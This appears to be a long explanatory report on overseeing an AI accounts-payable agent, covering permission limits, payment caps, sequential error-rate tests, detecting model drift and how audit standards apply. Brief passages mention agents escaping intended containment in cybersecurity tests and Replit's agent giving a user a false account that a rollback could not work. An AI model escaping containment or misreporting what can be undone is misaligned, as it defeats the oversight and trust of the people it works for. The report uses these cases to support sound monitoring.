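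The accounts-payable agent does need to edit live records, so the company has to set narrower permissions. The agent might be allowed to post invoices but not delete them, and to propose new bank details but not release payments. The gateway that records its requests can enforce these rules, as long as the agent can't reach the accounting system by another route. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their intended containment, so the company should attempt forbidden actions through the agent's account to test whether the limits hold.

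Efforts to limit rare and severe errors should start with the actions that can't be undone. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, classes financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.

### Calculating the loss before discovery

When the company can't make errors rarer, it can still reduce what they cost. The expected loss before someone discovers a problem is:

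changes per day × error rate × days to discovery × cost per error

The agent edits suppliers' bank details 200 times a week, or 40 times per working day. An error every two weeks means that 0.25% of these edits are wrong. If nobody notices for 30 working days, when suppliers begin to complain about missing payments, the expected loss is:

40 × 0.0025 × 30 × $40,000 = $120,000

The company could cap the agent's edits at ten a day and send the rest to a person. It could also cap total payments to a changed account at $2,000 until the supplier has confirmed the account or 30 working days have passed. An employee could also phone each supplier within two days of the edit. The table shows the expected loss and the loss if every edit were wrong.

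| Limits | Expected loss at a 0.25% error rate | Loss if every edit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $48 million |
| Ten edits a day | $30,000 | $12 million |
| $2,000 per changed account | $6,000 | $2.4 million |
| Both caps and a call within two days | $100 | $40,000 |

The last column does not depend on any estimate of the error rate. If all three limits worked and the phone calls exposed the fraud, the company would lose at most $40,000, even with a fraudster in complete control of the agent's edits.

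These limits also cost money because people have to handle 30 edits a day themselves and phone the suppliers about the agent's ten. At ten minutes each, the 40 edits take nearly seven hours of work a day. Honest suppliers who change banks may also have to wait for part of their money. The company can afford this for 200 edits a week but not for 50,000 changes.

A cap also has to cover the total paid. If the company limits each payment to $2,000 but not the total, an agent can send $10,000 in five payments. A fraudster could also spread the payments over several suppliers, so the company needs a daily limit across all changed accounts.

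### Delaying changes and testing reversals

A waiting period gives the company time to find an error before it does harm. For example, if an agent submits new bank details for a supplier on Monday, the accounting system can keep using the old ones until Wednesday. The delay helps only if somebody checks the change in the meantime. If staff check by phoning the supplier, and the call usually takes three days to arrange, a two-day wait will often end before they have spoken to anyone.

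The company needs a way to reverse changes that have already taken effect. The log contains the old values, but restoring them may not be enough. If the agent wrongly merged two suppliers and then posted 60 invoices to the combined record, someone has to separate the records and assign each invoice to the right supplier.

The company should practise reversing the agent's changes before it needs to. Staff can draw 100 of last month's changes at random, reverse them in a copy of the accounting system and check that the balances are correct. If all 100 reversals work, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that would fail is about 3%. Staff should also time the work, because a method that takes an hour per change would be too slow to correct 2,000 wrong tax codes.

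An agent's claim about whether a change can be reversed is poor evidence. Lemkin reported that Replit's agent told him a rollback couldn't restore his database, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

### Widening the limits gradually

The company can begin with tight limits and relax them as clean results accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a similar scheme by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars. The scheme ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a set period, so that exposure stays low while there is little evidence.

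For bank details, the company can derive the cap from the upper bound and the weekly loss it accepts:

cap per edit = accepted weekly loss ÷ (edits per week × upper bound)

If staff check 300 bank edits and find no errors, the bound on the error rate is 1%. With an accepted loss of $5,000, the cap is then 5,000 ÷ (200 × 0.01), or $2,500. After 3,000 checks with no errors, the bound falls to 0.1% and the cap rises to $25,000. Reaching 3,000 checks takes 15 weeks even if staff check every edit. When the vendor updates the model, the cap should return to $2,500 or less until staff have checked enough of the new version's edits.

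The calculation leaves out deliberate attacks, because the clean checks don't show how the agent would respond to a new one. The company should therefore cap daily payments to changed accounts at a fixed amount it could afford to lose, no matter how many clean checks it has.

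## Noticing when the error rate changes

The 0.52% upper bound from five weeks of checks covers only the changes the agent made in those weeks. It applies to the sixth week only if the agent keeps working the same way on the same kind of invoices, and the sample contains no evidence about whether it will. The company therefore has to keep sampling and needs a way to notice quickly when the rate rises.

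### What can change the rate

| What changes | Who changes it | Whether the company hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The company's staff or the agent's vendor | Yes for its own edits, often not for the vendor's |
| The model | The model's provider | Usually for a new version, not always for changes under the same name |
| The provider's servers and software | The model's provider | Rarely |
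| An invoice template | A supplier | Almost never |
| The kinds of cases | Suppliers, lawmakers or the company itself | Sometimes, for example after buying another business |
| A tool the agent uses | The accounting software's vendor or the IT department | Perhaps in release notes |

Changes by the model's provider are the hardest to see. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) explain that providers can alter a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its safety rules or the servers it runs on while customers keep using the same address. They cite a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A formatting change alone can stop code from running, so GPT-4 may not have become that much worse at programming, but software that relied on the old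 format would still have failed.

Sometimes the provider doesn't know that its model's answers have got worse either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that engineers had found the causes. A customer who waited for that announcement could have had weeks of affected work in its records.

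Vendors also edit instructions that their customers never see. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a personal blog post by ice-ice-bear, summarises a later Anthropic report on problems with its coding product and its toolkit for building agents. According to the post, a single line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task) caused a 3% drop in one evaluation.

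### An alarm at three errors

The accounts-payable company can set an alarm that goes off when the weekly sample of 300 contains three or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 0.2%, a sample contains 0.6 errors on average and has a 2.3% chance of containing three or more, so the company would get a false alarm about once every 44 weeks.

If the rate jumps to 2%, the sample contains six errors on average, and the alarm goes off in the first full week 94% of the time. By then the agent has made about 1,000 wrong changes. Smaller increases take longer to detect:

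| New error rate | Wrong changes a week | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait | Wrong changes before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 150 | 6% | 16 weeks | 2,400 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 19% | 5.2 weeks | 1,300 |
| 1% | 500 | 58% | 1.7 weeks | 870 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 94% | 1.1 weeks | 1,100 |

The agent makes the most wrong changes before the alarm when its error rate rises to 0.3%, but it would have made two thirds of them at the old rate. For every increase in the table, the agent makes a total of roughly 700 to 1,000 wrong changes above the usual 100 a week before the alarm.

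An alarm set at two errors would detect the increase to 0.5% in 2.3 weeks on average, but it would also give a false alarm about every eight weeks. The company may accept that if each false alarm takes a day to investigate. For severe errors, such as wrong bank details, the company already acts on a single confirmed case.

An AI judge that reads every change can give an earlier warning. With the same 80% catch rate and 2% false-flag rate, it flags about 216 of a working day's 10,000 changes if the error rate is 0.2% and about 356 if the rate is 2%. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 15, so the jump would stand out on the first day. A sudden rise is a good reason to check more changes the same day.

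The rise could also come from a change in the judge. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive versions of models that judge search results. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the assessments that Llama 3 had gotten right wrong, and Llama 3 got 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 had gotten right wrong. The company should avoid updating the agent and the judge in the same week, because it couldn't tell which update had changed the count.

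### Why stopping at a good result breaks an ordinary bound

A company that checks its results every week will be tempted to stop the test as soon as they look good. Each extra check gives a bad agent another chance to pass, as does extending the sample after an error.

Suppose the tolerable error rate is 0.5% and the agent's true rate is just above it. A single planned sample of 598 checks, with no errors allowed, would pass the agent about 5% of the time. If the company extends the sample to 947, 1,258 and then 1,549 checks whenever the agent fails, allowing one more error each time, the probability of passing rises to about 11%. Further extensions raise it more. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who continually checks an ordinary significance test will eventually get a "significant" result even when there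 is no real effect.

Ameur and colleagues measured the effect in 200 simulated series of agent runs. They recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the series.

False alarms also accumulate, so a 2.3% chance of one each week becomes a 70% chance of at least one in a year.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that remains valid when the results are examined after every check. The company first chooses an error rate it would accept, such as 0.2%, and one it would not, such as 1%. After each check, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at 1% than at 0.2%.

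The ratio starts at 1. An error is five times as likely at 1% as at 0.2%, so each error multiplies the ratio by 5. A correct change is slightly less likely at 1%, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.99 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.992. The company stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits, which depend on the risks it is willing to take. If it accepts about a 5% risk of each wrong conclusion, the limits are:

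- 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, where it concludes that the rate is too high
- 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 1/19, where it concludes that the rate is acceptable

A run of 366 correct changes brings the ratio down to 1/19. Each error multiplies the ratio by five, and it takes about 200 more correct changes to cancel that increase. Three errors in the first 237 checks push the ratio above 19.

Wald's test takes about 570 checks on average if the true error rate is 0.2%, and about 400 if it is 1%. A fixed sample would need 913 for similar protection. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) gives the example of a less accurate agent whose success rate may have dropped from 90% to 80%. A fixed sample needs about 109 runs, while Wald's test needs an average of 52 if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse.

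The test has two drawbacks for monitoring. First, it only distinguishes between two error rates and doesn't bound the true one. If the true rate is 0.5%, neither result describes the agent well. Second, if the company keeps updating the ratio instead of stopping at 1/19, a long good record hides a later problem. After 3,000 correct changes, the ratio is so small that even 16 errors in a row wouldn't bring it up to 19. A common remedy, the CUSUM chart, resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so old successes can't offset new errors.

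### A bound that stays valid at every look

A confidence sequence gives the company a new bound after every check, with at least a 95% chance that all these bounds are correct. The company can therefore look at the results at any time and stop checking for any reason. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, construct such sequences from imaginary bets.

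To test whether the error rate could be 1%, the company opens an imaginary account with $1. Before each check, it bets that the change will be correct. The odds are fair if exactly 1% of changes are wrong. With a moderate stake, a correct change multiplies the account by 1.005 and an error multiplies it by 0.505. At an error rate of 1%, the average result is no gain and no loss:

0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

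The account tends to shrink if the true rate is above 1% and to grow if it is well below 1%. By Ville's inequality, an account starting at $1 with only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how many bets the company makes. So if the account reaches $20, the company can reject an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

Suppose the company finds no errors in the first week and one in the second:

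| Time | Total checks | Total errors | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| End of week 1 | 300 | 0 | $4.46 |
| End of week 2 | 600 | 1 | $10.02 |
| During week 3 | 739 | 1 | $20.04 |

The company can rule out 1% partway through the third week. It keeps a similar account for every other possible rate, and the upper bound is the lowest rate it has ruled out. For the five weeks with three errors in 1,500 checks, the same kind of stake gives a bound of about 0.68%. This is higher than the ordinary bound of 0.52% because it lets the company look at the results at any time.

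The stake affects how quickly the account grows. If a correct change added 1% to the account, the company could rule out an error rate of 1% after 302 error-free checks, compared with 299 for an ordinary sample. But a single error would wipe out 99% of the account. The company must choose each stake before it sees the result, although it can base the choice on earlier results. Shekhar and colleagues use a rule that raises the stake when past results have been consistently favourable.

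In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, a confidence sequence contained the true error rate at every check in 99.5% of the series. The method's coverage guarantee requires that the agent stay the same and that tasks be drawn independently. After an update, the company has to start a new sequence, because the evidence in the old one came from a different agent.

Shekhar and colleagues designed their method for auditors estimating what share of a fixed set of recorded money is misstated. The auditor draws transactions in proportion to their value, as in monetary unit sampling, and stops when the confidence interval for that share is narrow enough. An AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong can make the interval narrower, and the method adjusts to ignore them if they prove useless. In simulations, drawing by value required fewer checks than giving every transaction the same chance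 of selection, especially when a few transactions were much larger than the rest. Since the set of transactions is fixed, a company could use the method to estimate how much of last month's money was misposted, but the result wouldn't carry over to next month.

### Looking for a group of cases that fails

Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of account to test whether an AI system performs badly on some sizeable group of cases. The checker may choose which cases to check next based on earlier results, which an ordinary sample doesn't allow.

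Suppose a checker suspects that one supplier's invoices have an error rate above 0.5%, perhaps around 5%. Each error multiplies the account by 0.05 ÷ 0.005, or 10, and each correct change multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.955. Two errors among 20 invoices bring the account from $1 to about $43, which is above the $20 needed to conclude that the supplier's error rate exceeds 0.5%. If the checker had searched other suppliers first, those checks would have to go into the same account. Otherwise the checker could keep opening accounts until one reached $20 by luck.

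A long unsuccessful search would drain the account. To avoid this, one version of the method divides the initial dollar among bets that start at different times. Combined with stakes that adapted to the results, this version did best in the tests. The researchers applied it to a program that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An automated checker learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which were not specified in advance.

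Some tests needed only about 20 cases, but the failing groups had much higher error rates than an accounts department would see. The method also doesn't bound the average error rate, because the checker seeks out difficult cases. A system can pass because the checker searched in the wrong places. In the simulations, systems with a real weakness often passed when the search strategy was less adaptable.

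### Testing an update before it goes live

When the company knows about an update, it can look for new errors before they reach the books. In regression testing, it runs the new version on a fixed set of cases and compares the results with the old version's. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this after any change to the model or prompt templates, and after a major change to the documents the system searches. The set should include past failures as well as routine work.

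An update can raise a model's average score and still introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of 500 programming problems, each new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems its predecessor had solved. No single signal, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would go wrong. A confidence threshold that worked before an update may therefore miss the new errors.

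Chishti and colleagues propose setting separate requirements for each kind of risk, so that an improvement in one can't hide a failure in another. The company might require the new version to make no errors in 500 test edits to bank details, whatever its score on taxi fares. If an update fails, the company can keep the old version, change the instructions or route the affected work to people. The researchers tried this approach on only 25 prompts, largely by hand. With the same named model, one database function passed its tests one day and failed one of them the next. They suspect the provider changed the model without announcing it, although ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

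To separate real deterioration from such variation, Bhardwaj runs each case many times and allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the range narrows to 85% to 94%, and the agent passes.

Bhardwaj also compares "fingerprints" of an agent's behaviour, such as how much text it writes and which steps it takes. He reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. But every agent in that comparison kept a 100% success rate, so the pass/fail tests had no loss of accuracy to detect. A changed fingerprint is a reason to look more closely, but the experiment doesn't show that fingerprints reveal wrong entries.

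These comparisons need many cases when error rates are as low as they are in accounts payable. Bhardwaj's formula gives about 1,600 cases for each version to detect an increase from 0.2% to 1% with 90% probability. The company can save most of the human work by running both versions on the same cases and checking only those where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 5,000 past changes. An accountant spends ten hours on the 60 and finds that only the new version was wrong in 25, only the old version was wrong in 20, and both answers were acceptable in 15. The new version's overall error rate is therefore 0.1 percentage points higher. If 18 of its 25 new errors involve credit notes, the company can install the update and send credit notes to a person.

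The same test set can reveal unannounced updates. Every night, the company could run the agent on 200 old invoices in a copy of its accounting system and count how many answers differ from the night before. If two or three normally differ, 15 differences in one night would suggest that something has changed.

### Checking everything after an error

So far the company has checked the same number of changes every week. In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Labs published a factory inspection plan that adjusts the amount of checking to recent results. The inspector starts by checking every item. After a set number of good items in a row, the inspector checks only a random fraction. As soon as one of those is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until the same number in a row are good again.

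Full checking of all 50,000 changes is impossible, but the company could use the plan for its 600 scanned invoices a week. Suppose staff check every scanned invoice until 100 in a row are right, then a random 10%. If they correct every error they find, the long-run results depend on the agent's error rate:

| Agent's error rate on scanned invoices | Share that staff check | Share still wrong afterwards |
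|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

At any steady error rate, no more than about 1.1% of the scanned invoices remain wrong in the long run. When the agent gets worse, the staff check more and catch most of the extra errors. The 1.1% limit holds if errors are independent and the checkers miss none.

The plan is slowest to detect a change in the error rate just after staff have reduced checking to a 10% sample. If the error rate then jumps to 5%, an average of 200 invoices pass before the sample includes a wrong one, and about ten of those 200 are wrong. Full checking takes 100 hours a week, so the company needs people who can take on the work at short notice. If it doesn't have them, it can hold the scanned invoices until someone is free to approve them. In any estimate of the error rate, each error from the 10% sample counts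 ten times.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose one week's sample of 300 contains five errors. The company should first restrict the agent, before anyone knows the cause. It can require a person to approve all invoice postings, or raise the confidence threshold so that the agent refers more of them. If the five errors clearly have something in common, a narrower restriction may be enough. The caps on payments limit the loss in the meantime.

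The staff then compare the log records of the five errors to find the cause. In this example, the errors came from the same model version and prompt version as nearly all the correct changes, so an update to either is unlikely to be the cause. But four of the five invoices came from suppliers that use the same invoicing software. Its new template puts the pre-tax amount where the total used to be, and the agent posted that amount. The fifth error, a wrong department code, seems unrelated.

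The sample missed many more errors like these four. The staff search the log for every invoice with the new template, starting on the day it first appeared rather than at the beginning of the sampled week. They find 1,150. Fixed code compares each posted amount with the total on the invoice and finds 940 wrong postings. The staff first correct the postings for unpaid invoices, which can still be paid in full and on time, and then contact the suppliers that the company has underpaid. If they use a program to make the corrections, they should check a sample of its work too.

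A search can be too narrow. If the staff had looked only at the four suppliers in the sample, they would have missed the other suppliers that use the software. They can test the search by checking a fresh random sample of the week's other invoices for the same mistake.

After the company changes the agent's instructions and adds the new template to its regression tests, it starts a new population. It resets the count of clean checks to zero because the earlier bounds describe a combination of agent and templates that no longer exists.

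The five errors stay in the record of the old period. The company should start a new population only when it can name and date what changed. If it investigates an alarm and finds no cause, the errors may have been bad luck, but they still count. If the company started a new population after every bad week, its bounds would look excellent, but it would not know how often its agent is wrong.

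## How far auditors' tests of controls fit an AI agent

Financial auditors face much the same problem as the accounts-payable company. They can't recheck every entry, so they test a small sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. They also have long-established rules for testing software, and some of their tests need only one transaction. Several of these methods suit an agent, but the ones that need the fewest checks depend on assumptions an agent doesn't meet.

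### What a financial audit tests

An auditor tests both amounts and controls. To test an amount, the auditor might ask a supplier how much the company owes it and compare the answer with the ledger. A control is a procedure that prevents or detects errors, such as the three-way match, in which each invoice is compared with the purchase order and the record of goods received. To test that control, the auditor might take 25 paid invoices and look for evidence that somebody made the comparison for each one.

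The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the US. At many of these companies, the auditor gives an opinion on the controls as well as the accounts, under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws in the controls that could reasonably let a significant misstatement into the accounts. If there is even one, the auditor can't call the controls effective, even if the accounts are correct.

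Under AS 2201, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just from finding no wrong amounts, and has to test the control directly. Correct entries likewise don't show that the agent followed every step, so the company counts skipped steps separately from wrong entries. AS 2315, the PCAOB's sampling standard, uses the term "dual-purpose sample" for a sample that tests both a control and the recorded amounts, and tells auditors to evaluate the two results separately.

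The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single date, the end of the financial year. If the agent misposted invoices from March to May and the company fixed the problem in June, the auditor could still give a clean opinion on the controls as of December. That opinion would not show the earlier errors, even if they had left a supplier unpaid in April.

### Materiality

A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to influence a reasonable investor's decisions. Auditors usually start with a monetary threshold, commonly 5% of pre-tax profit. Suppose the accounts-payable company earns $60 million a year before tax and its auditor sets materiality at $3 million.

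At an error rate of 0.2%, the agent makes 5,200 wrong changes a year. If they average $50 each, they misstate profit by at most $260,000, assuming nobody corrects them and they all push profit in the same direction. That is less than a tenth of the auditor's $3 million limit.

Many errors that harm suppliers don't misstate the accounts. If the agent delays a payment by three weeks, the ledger still correctly shows that the company owes the money. If the agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster, the loss is 1.3% of materiality, but the supplier may be unable to pay its staff. AS 2201 lets the auditor skip any control whose failure couldn't reasonably cause a material misstatement, so the auditor may never look at the agent's edits to suppliers' addresses.

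The accounts can also be materially misstated when the error rate is very low. Posting one $4 million invoice twice would be enough, although it is only one error in the year's 2.6 million changes. The company therefore needs limits on error rates to protect its suppliers and staff, as well as the auditor's limit on money.

### Why one test can be enough for ordinary software

Suppose a few lines of code block any payment above $2,000 to a supplier's newly changed account. An auditor can submit a payment of $2,001 in a copy of the system and see whether the code blocks it. Auditors customarily test an automated control like this only once for each kind of case it handles. Here they might also submit a payment of $2,000, which should go through.

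This works because the code either contains the right comparison or doesn't, so under the same conditions it blocks every excessive payment or none. Its error rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, and one successful test rules out 100%.

An agent's error rate can be anything in between. If the agent codes one randomly chosen invoice correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/1) = 95%

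One clean test therefore can't rule out an agent that gets 19 of every 20 invoices wrong.

AS 2201 also allows auditors to test an automated control once and rely on the result in later years. The PCAOB calls this "benchmarking", which is unrelated to the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI models. It reasons that fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure.

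This strategy has two main conditions. First, the company must have effective general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control hasn't changed since the original test.

### Applying the conditions to an agent

An agent is fully automated, so the PCAOB's premise that automated controls are free of human lapses is true of it. But that premise justifies relying on one test only if software without those lapses behaves consistently. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next.

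The condition that nothing has changed is also hard to meet. The company can require approval for edits to the agent's instructions, but it can't stop the model's provider from changing the model or the servers it runs on. So the agent could behave differently than it did when the auditor tested it, even if all the company's general controls are working.

With ordinary software, an auditor can sometimes check a report of compilation dates, which show when programmers last built the program from its source code. A customer who uses a model over the internet often sees only a version name and has to trust the provider about what that name covers. The company's nightly run of 200 old invoices provides some independent evidence, but only about changes that affect those invoices.

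A vendor could also replace a fixed rule with a language model in a routine software update. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US audit firms, warns of "invisible AI" in everyday accounting systems. If the auditor doesn't notice the replacement, last year's test of the rule will still seem to apply.

The PCAOB adds that an automated control may depend on other files. For example, a program that calculates interest works only if its table of rates is correct. The agent depends in the same way on the accounting manual, the supplier records and the text of every invoice. If it also consults past entries, each entry it posts changes the data it will use later.

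Auditors must also consider how stable the software is and whether they can match the control to a defined program. They can trace a $2,000 payment cap to a line of code, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that classifies client dinners as entertainment.

According to the PCAOB, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software that is very unlikely to change, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. Customers also can't change a model that runs on the provider's servers, but the provider can.

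A company could come closer to meeting the conditions by running an openly available model on its own servers. It could store a hash of the model's weights and use it to show the auditor a year later that the weights hadn't changed. The agent's answers might still vary from one run to the next, so the auditor couldn't carry forward a conclusion that the agent is always right. The auditor could carry forward last year's error rate, provided the instructions and the kinds of invoices hadn't changed.

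Even for ordinary software, an auditor has to repeat the original test from time to time. One reason the PCAOB gives is a change in the business. A program written for positive amounts may stop working when someone posts a credit, which is a negative amount. The new invoice template that led the agent to post pre-tax amounts was a similar change.

The fixed code around the agent, such as the payment cap and the gateway that stops the agent from deleting invoices, can still meet all these conditions. An auditor can test each rule once and rely on the result as long as the code and its settings stay the same.

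The confidence threshold needs two kinds of test. A single test can show that the software holds back a change scored 0.89 when the threshold is 0.90, but showing that few of the changes scored above 0.90 are wrong takes hundreds or thousands of cases.

### Sampling a control that sometimes fails

Auditors don't expect people to perform a control perfectly every time. For controls that people perform, AS 2315 describes a sampling method that fits an agent much better than a single test does. The auditor looks for deviations, cases where someone skipped the control or performed it wrongly.

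Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The auditor also estimates how many deviations the sample is likely to contain, because allowing for deviations requires a larger sample. Finally, the auditor sets an acceptable risk of relying on the control too much, which happens if the sample supports the planned reliance but the true deviation rate is above the tolerable rate. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor might accept a risk of 5% to 10%. Relying on a control too little is less serious because it leads mainly to extra work.

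If the tolerable deviation rate is 5% and the auditor will take a 5% risk of accepting a control that is worse than that, a sample of 59 items with no deviations is enough. Allowing for one deviation raises the sample to 93. In the PCAOB's example of a sample of 60, the auditor may accept the control if there are no deviations and may reject it if there are two or more. The example doesn't cover a single deviation. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 60 has no deviations 4.6% of the time and at most one 19% of the time, so an auditor who accepts the control despite one deviation takes about four times the risk.

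By custom, auditors often check only 25 items for a control that people perform many times a day. This is reasonable if the tolerable failure rate is 10%, because a control that fails 10% of the time has only a 7% chance of showing no failures in 25 items. The table shows what these sample sizes would mean for the accounts-payable agent.

| Checks with no errors | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Wrong changes a week at the bound | Chance that an agent with a 2% error rate passes |
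|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 47,500 | 98% |
| 25 | 11.3% | about 5,600 | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 2,400 | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 | 0.2% |

The rules behind these sample sizes will not change when amendments to both standards take effect on 15 December 2026. The amendments accompany QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the final changes to QC 1000 in early November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

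The PCAOB is changing only paragraph .11 of AS 2315, which covers mistakes unrelated to sampling, such as failing to recognise an error in a document. The current paragraph refers to AS 1110, an older standard. According to Accounting Today, the PCAOB will withdraw that standard on the same day, so the amendment may only update the reference. In AS 2201, the PCAOB is changing a paragraph on planning and adding paragraph .99, but it is leaving the paragraphs on automated controls unchanged.

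### Why auditors accept such small samples

An upper bound of 11.3% looks alarming, but the auditor has other evidence about the accounts. AS 2315 describes how the different kinds of evidence combine:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × detail risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material misstatement occurs and neither the company's controls nor the auditor catches it. Inherent risk is the chance that one would occur if there were no controls, and control risk is the chance that the company's controls would miss it. The auditor makes broad comparisons, such as this year's travel costs with last year's, and tests a sample of individual amounts. Analytical risk is the chance that the comparisons miss the misstatement, and detail risk is the chance that the sample does.

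In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and assumes the worst about inherent risk:

5% ≈ 100% × 50% × 30% × 33%

This auditor trusts the controls to stop half of all material misstatements and the comparisons to reveal 70% of those that remain. The auditor can then accept a one-in-three chance that the sample of amounts misses a material misstatement. The PCAOB says the formula leaves out some factors, and the percentages are the auditor's judgements rather than measurements.

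An auditor's sample of 25 approvals supports only the figure for control risk, but the accounts-payable company's weekly sample may be its only evidence about some errors, such as client dinners posted to travel. The PCAOB warns auditors that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because "an audit includes many interrelated tests and sources of evidence". For the same reason, a company that operates an agent can't simply adopt the auditor's sample sizes.

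The auditor's tolerable rate also applies to a less harmful kind of failure than an agent's error. If clerks skip approval for 5% of invoices and 2% of all invoices are wrong, only 0.1% are both wrong and unapproved, assuming the two problems are unrelated. When the agent chooses the wrong account, the entry is wrong without any second failure.

The company could combine several kinds of evidence, as an auditor does. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of changes wrong, fixed code misses 40% of those errors, and suppliers' monthly statements fail to reveal half of the rest:

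0.5% × 40% × 50% = 0.1%

The company would have to measure each percentage, and the multiplication is valid only if the two checks miss errors independently. Neither check would catch a wrong department code. If all the agent's errors were of this kind, the error rate would stay at 0.5%.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Management also has to assess the company's own controls, and most companies use COSO's framework for this. COSO released its guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte. The guidance applies the existing framework to AI. It advises treating AI outputs as claims, which means that a person should look for evidence before accepting them, and for more evidence when the outputs are riskier.

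How much evidence the company needs also depends on what COSO calls reliance. Management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches journal entries with supporting documents, and a manager approves the postings after looking only at the system's output. If the system only suggests the matches, and a person redoes all or a sample of them before documenting the approval, management is not relying on it.

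The accounts-payable company falls between these two examples. Its staff redo a sample of 300 changes, but the agent has already posted all 50,000, and the other 49,700 depend on the agent alone. The company should therefore treat itself as relying on the agent. If it used the sample to argue otherwise, it could justify keeping less evidence for a process that needs more.

When reliance exists, COSO expects the company to keep its log, explain how it chose its sample, and resolve the exceptions it finds. COSO also recommends that people regularly review a sample of transactions and occasionally repeat reconciliations by hand. It lets the company choose the sample size. A good explanation would state the error rate the company can tolerate and show that the sample is large enough to test against that rate.

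COSO lists several other ways to check an AI system. One is to review exceptions by risk, but this misses errors in changes that nobody flagged. Another is to compare the answers of several models, but models from different developers can make the same mistake. Even with these checks, the company would still need its random sample.

COSO also suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may have to change, because an AI system's output is probabilistic. A company could set acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias, data leaks and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. One payment of $2,001 that gets past the $2,000 cap proves that the code is broken, but one wrong posting in 300 by an agent may be consistent with an error rate the company has decided to accept.

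Auditors have long set a tolerable rate of deviation for controls that people perform, and COSO is extending that allowance to software. But auditors also have to consider why a deviation happened, since carelessness has different implications from a misunderstood instruction or fraud. An agent's error on a new invoice template, for example, may mean there are hundreds more like it. A single wrong edit to bank details should still count as a failure, even if the overall error rate is tolerable.

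### Whether the existing standards are enough

Accountants disagree about whether existing rules are adequate for AI agents. In the US, much of the argument concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance directors to certify their companies' financial reports and management to assess the controls over financial reporting.

*Artificial Intelligence*, from the accounting firm BDO, argues that AI doesn't require entirely new categories of general IT controls. The usual ones cover access, program changes, computer operations and program development. BDO would extend them to the model, the agent and the software that supplies the agent with data. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, from the consultancy Uniqus, says companies should include agents in their Sarbanes-Oxley programmes and document them "like any other control". COSO calls its framework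 a "durable foundation", provided companies take the particular features of generative AI into account.

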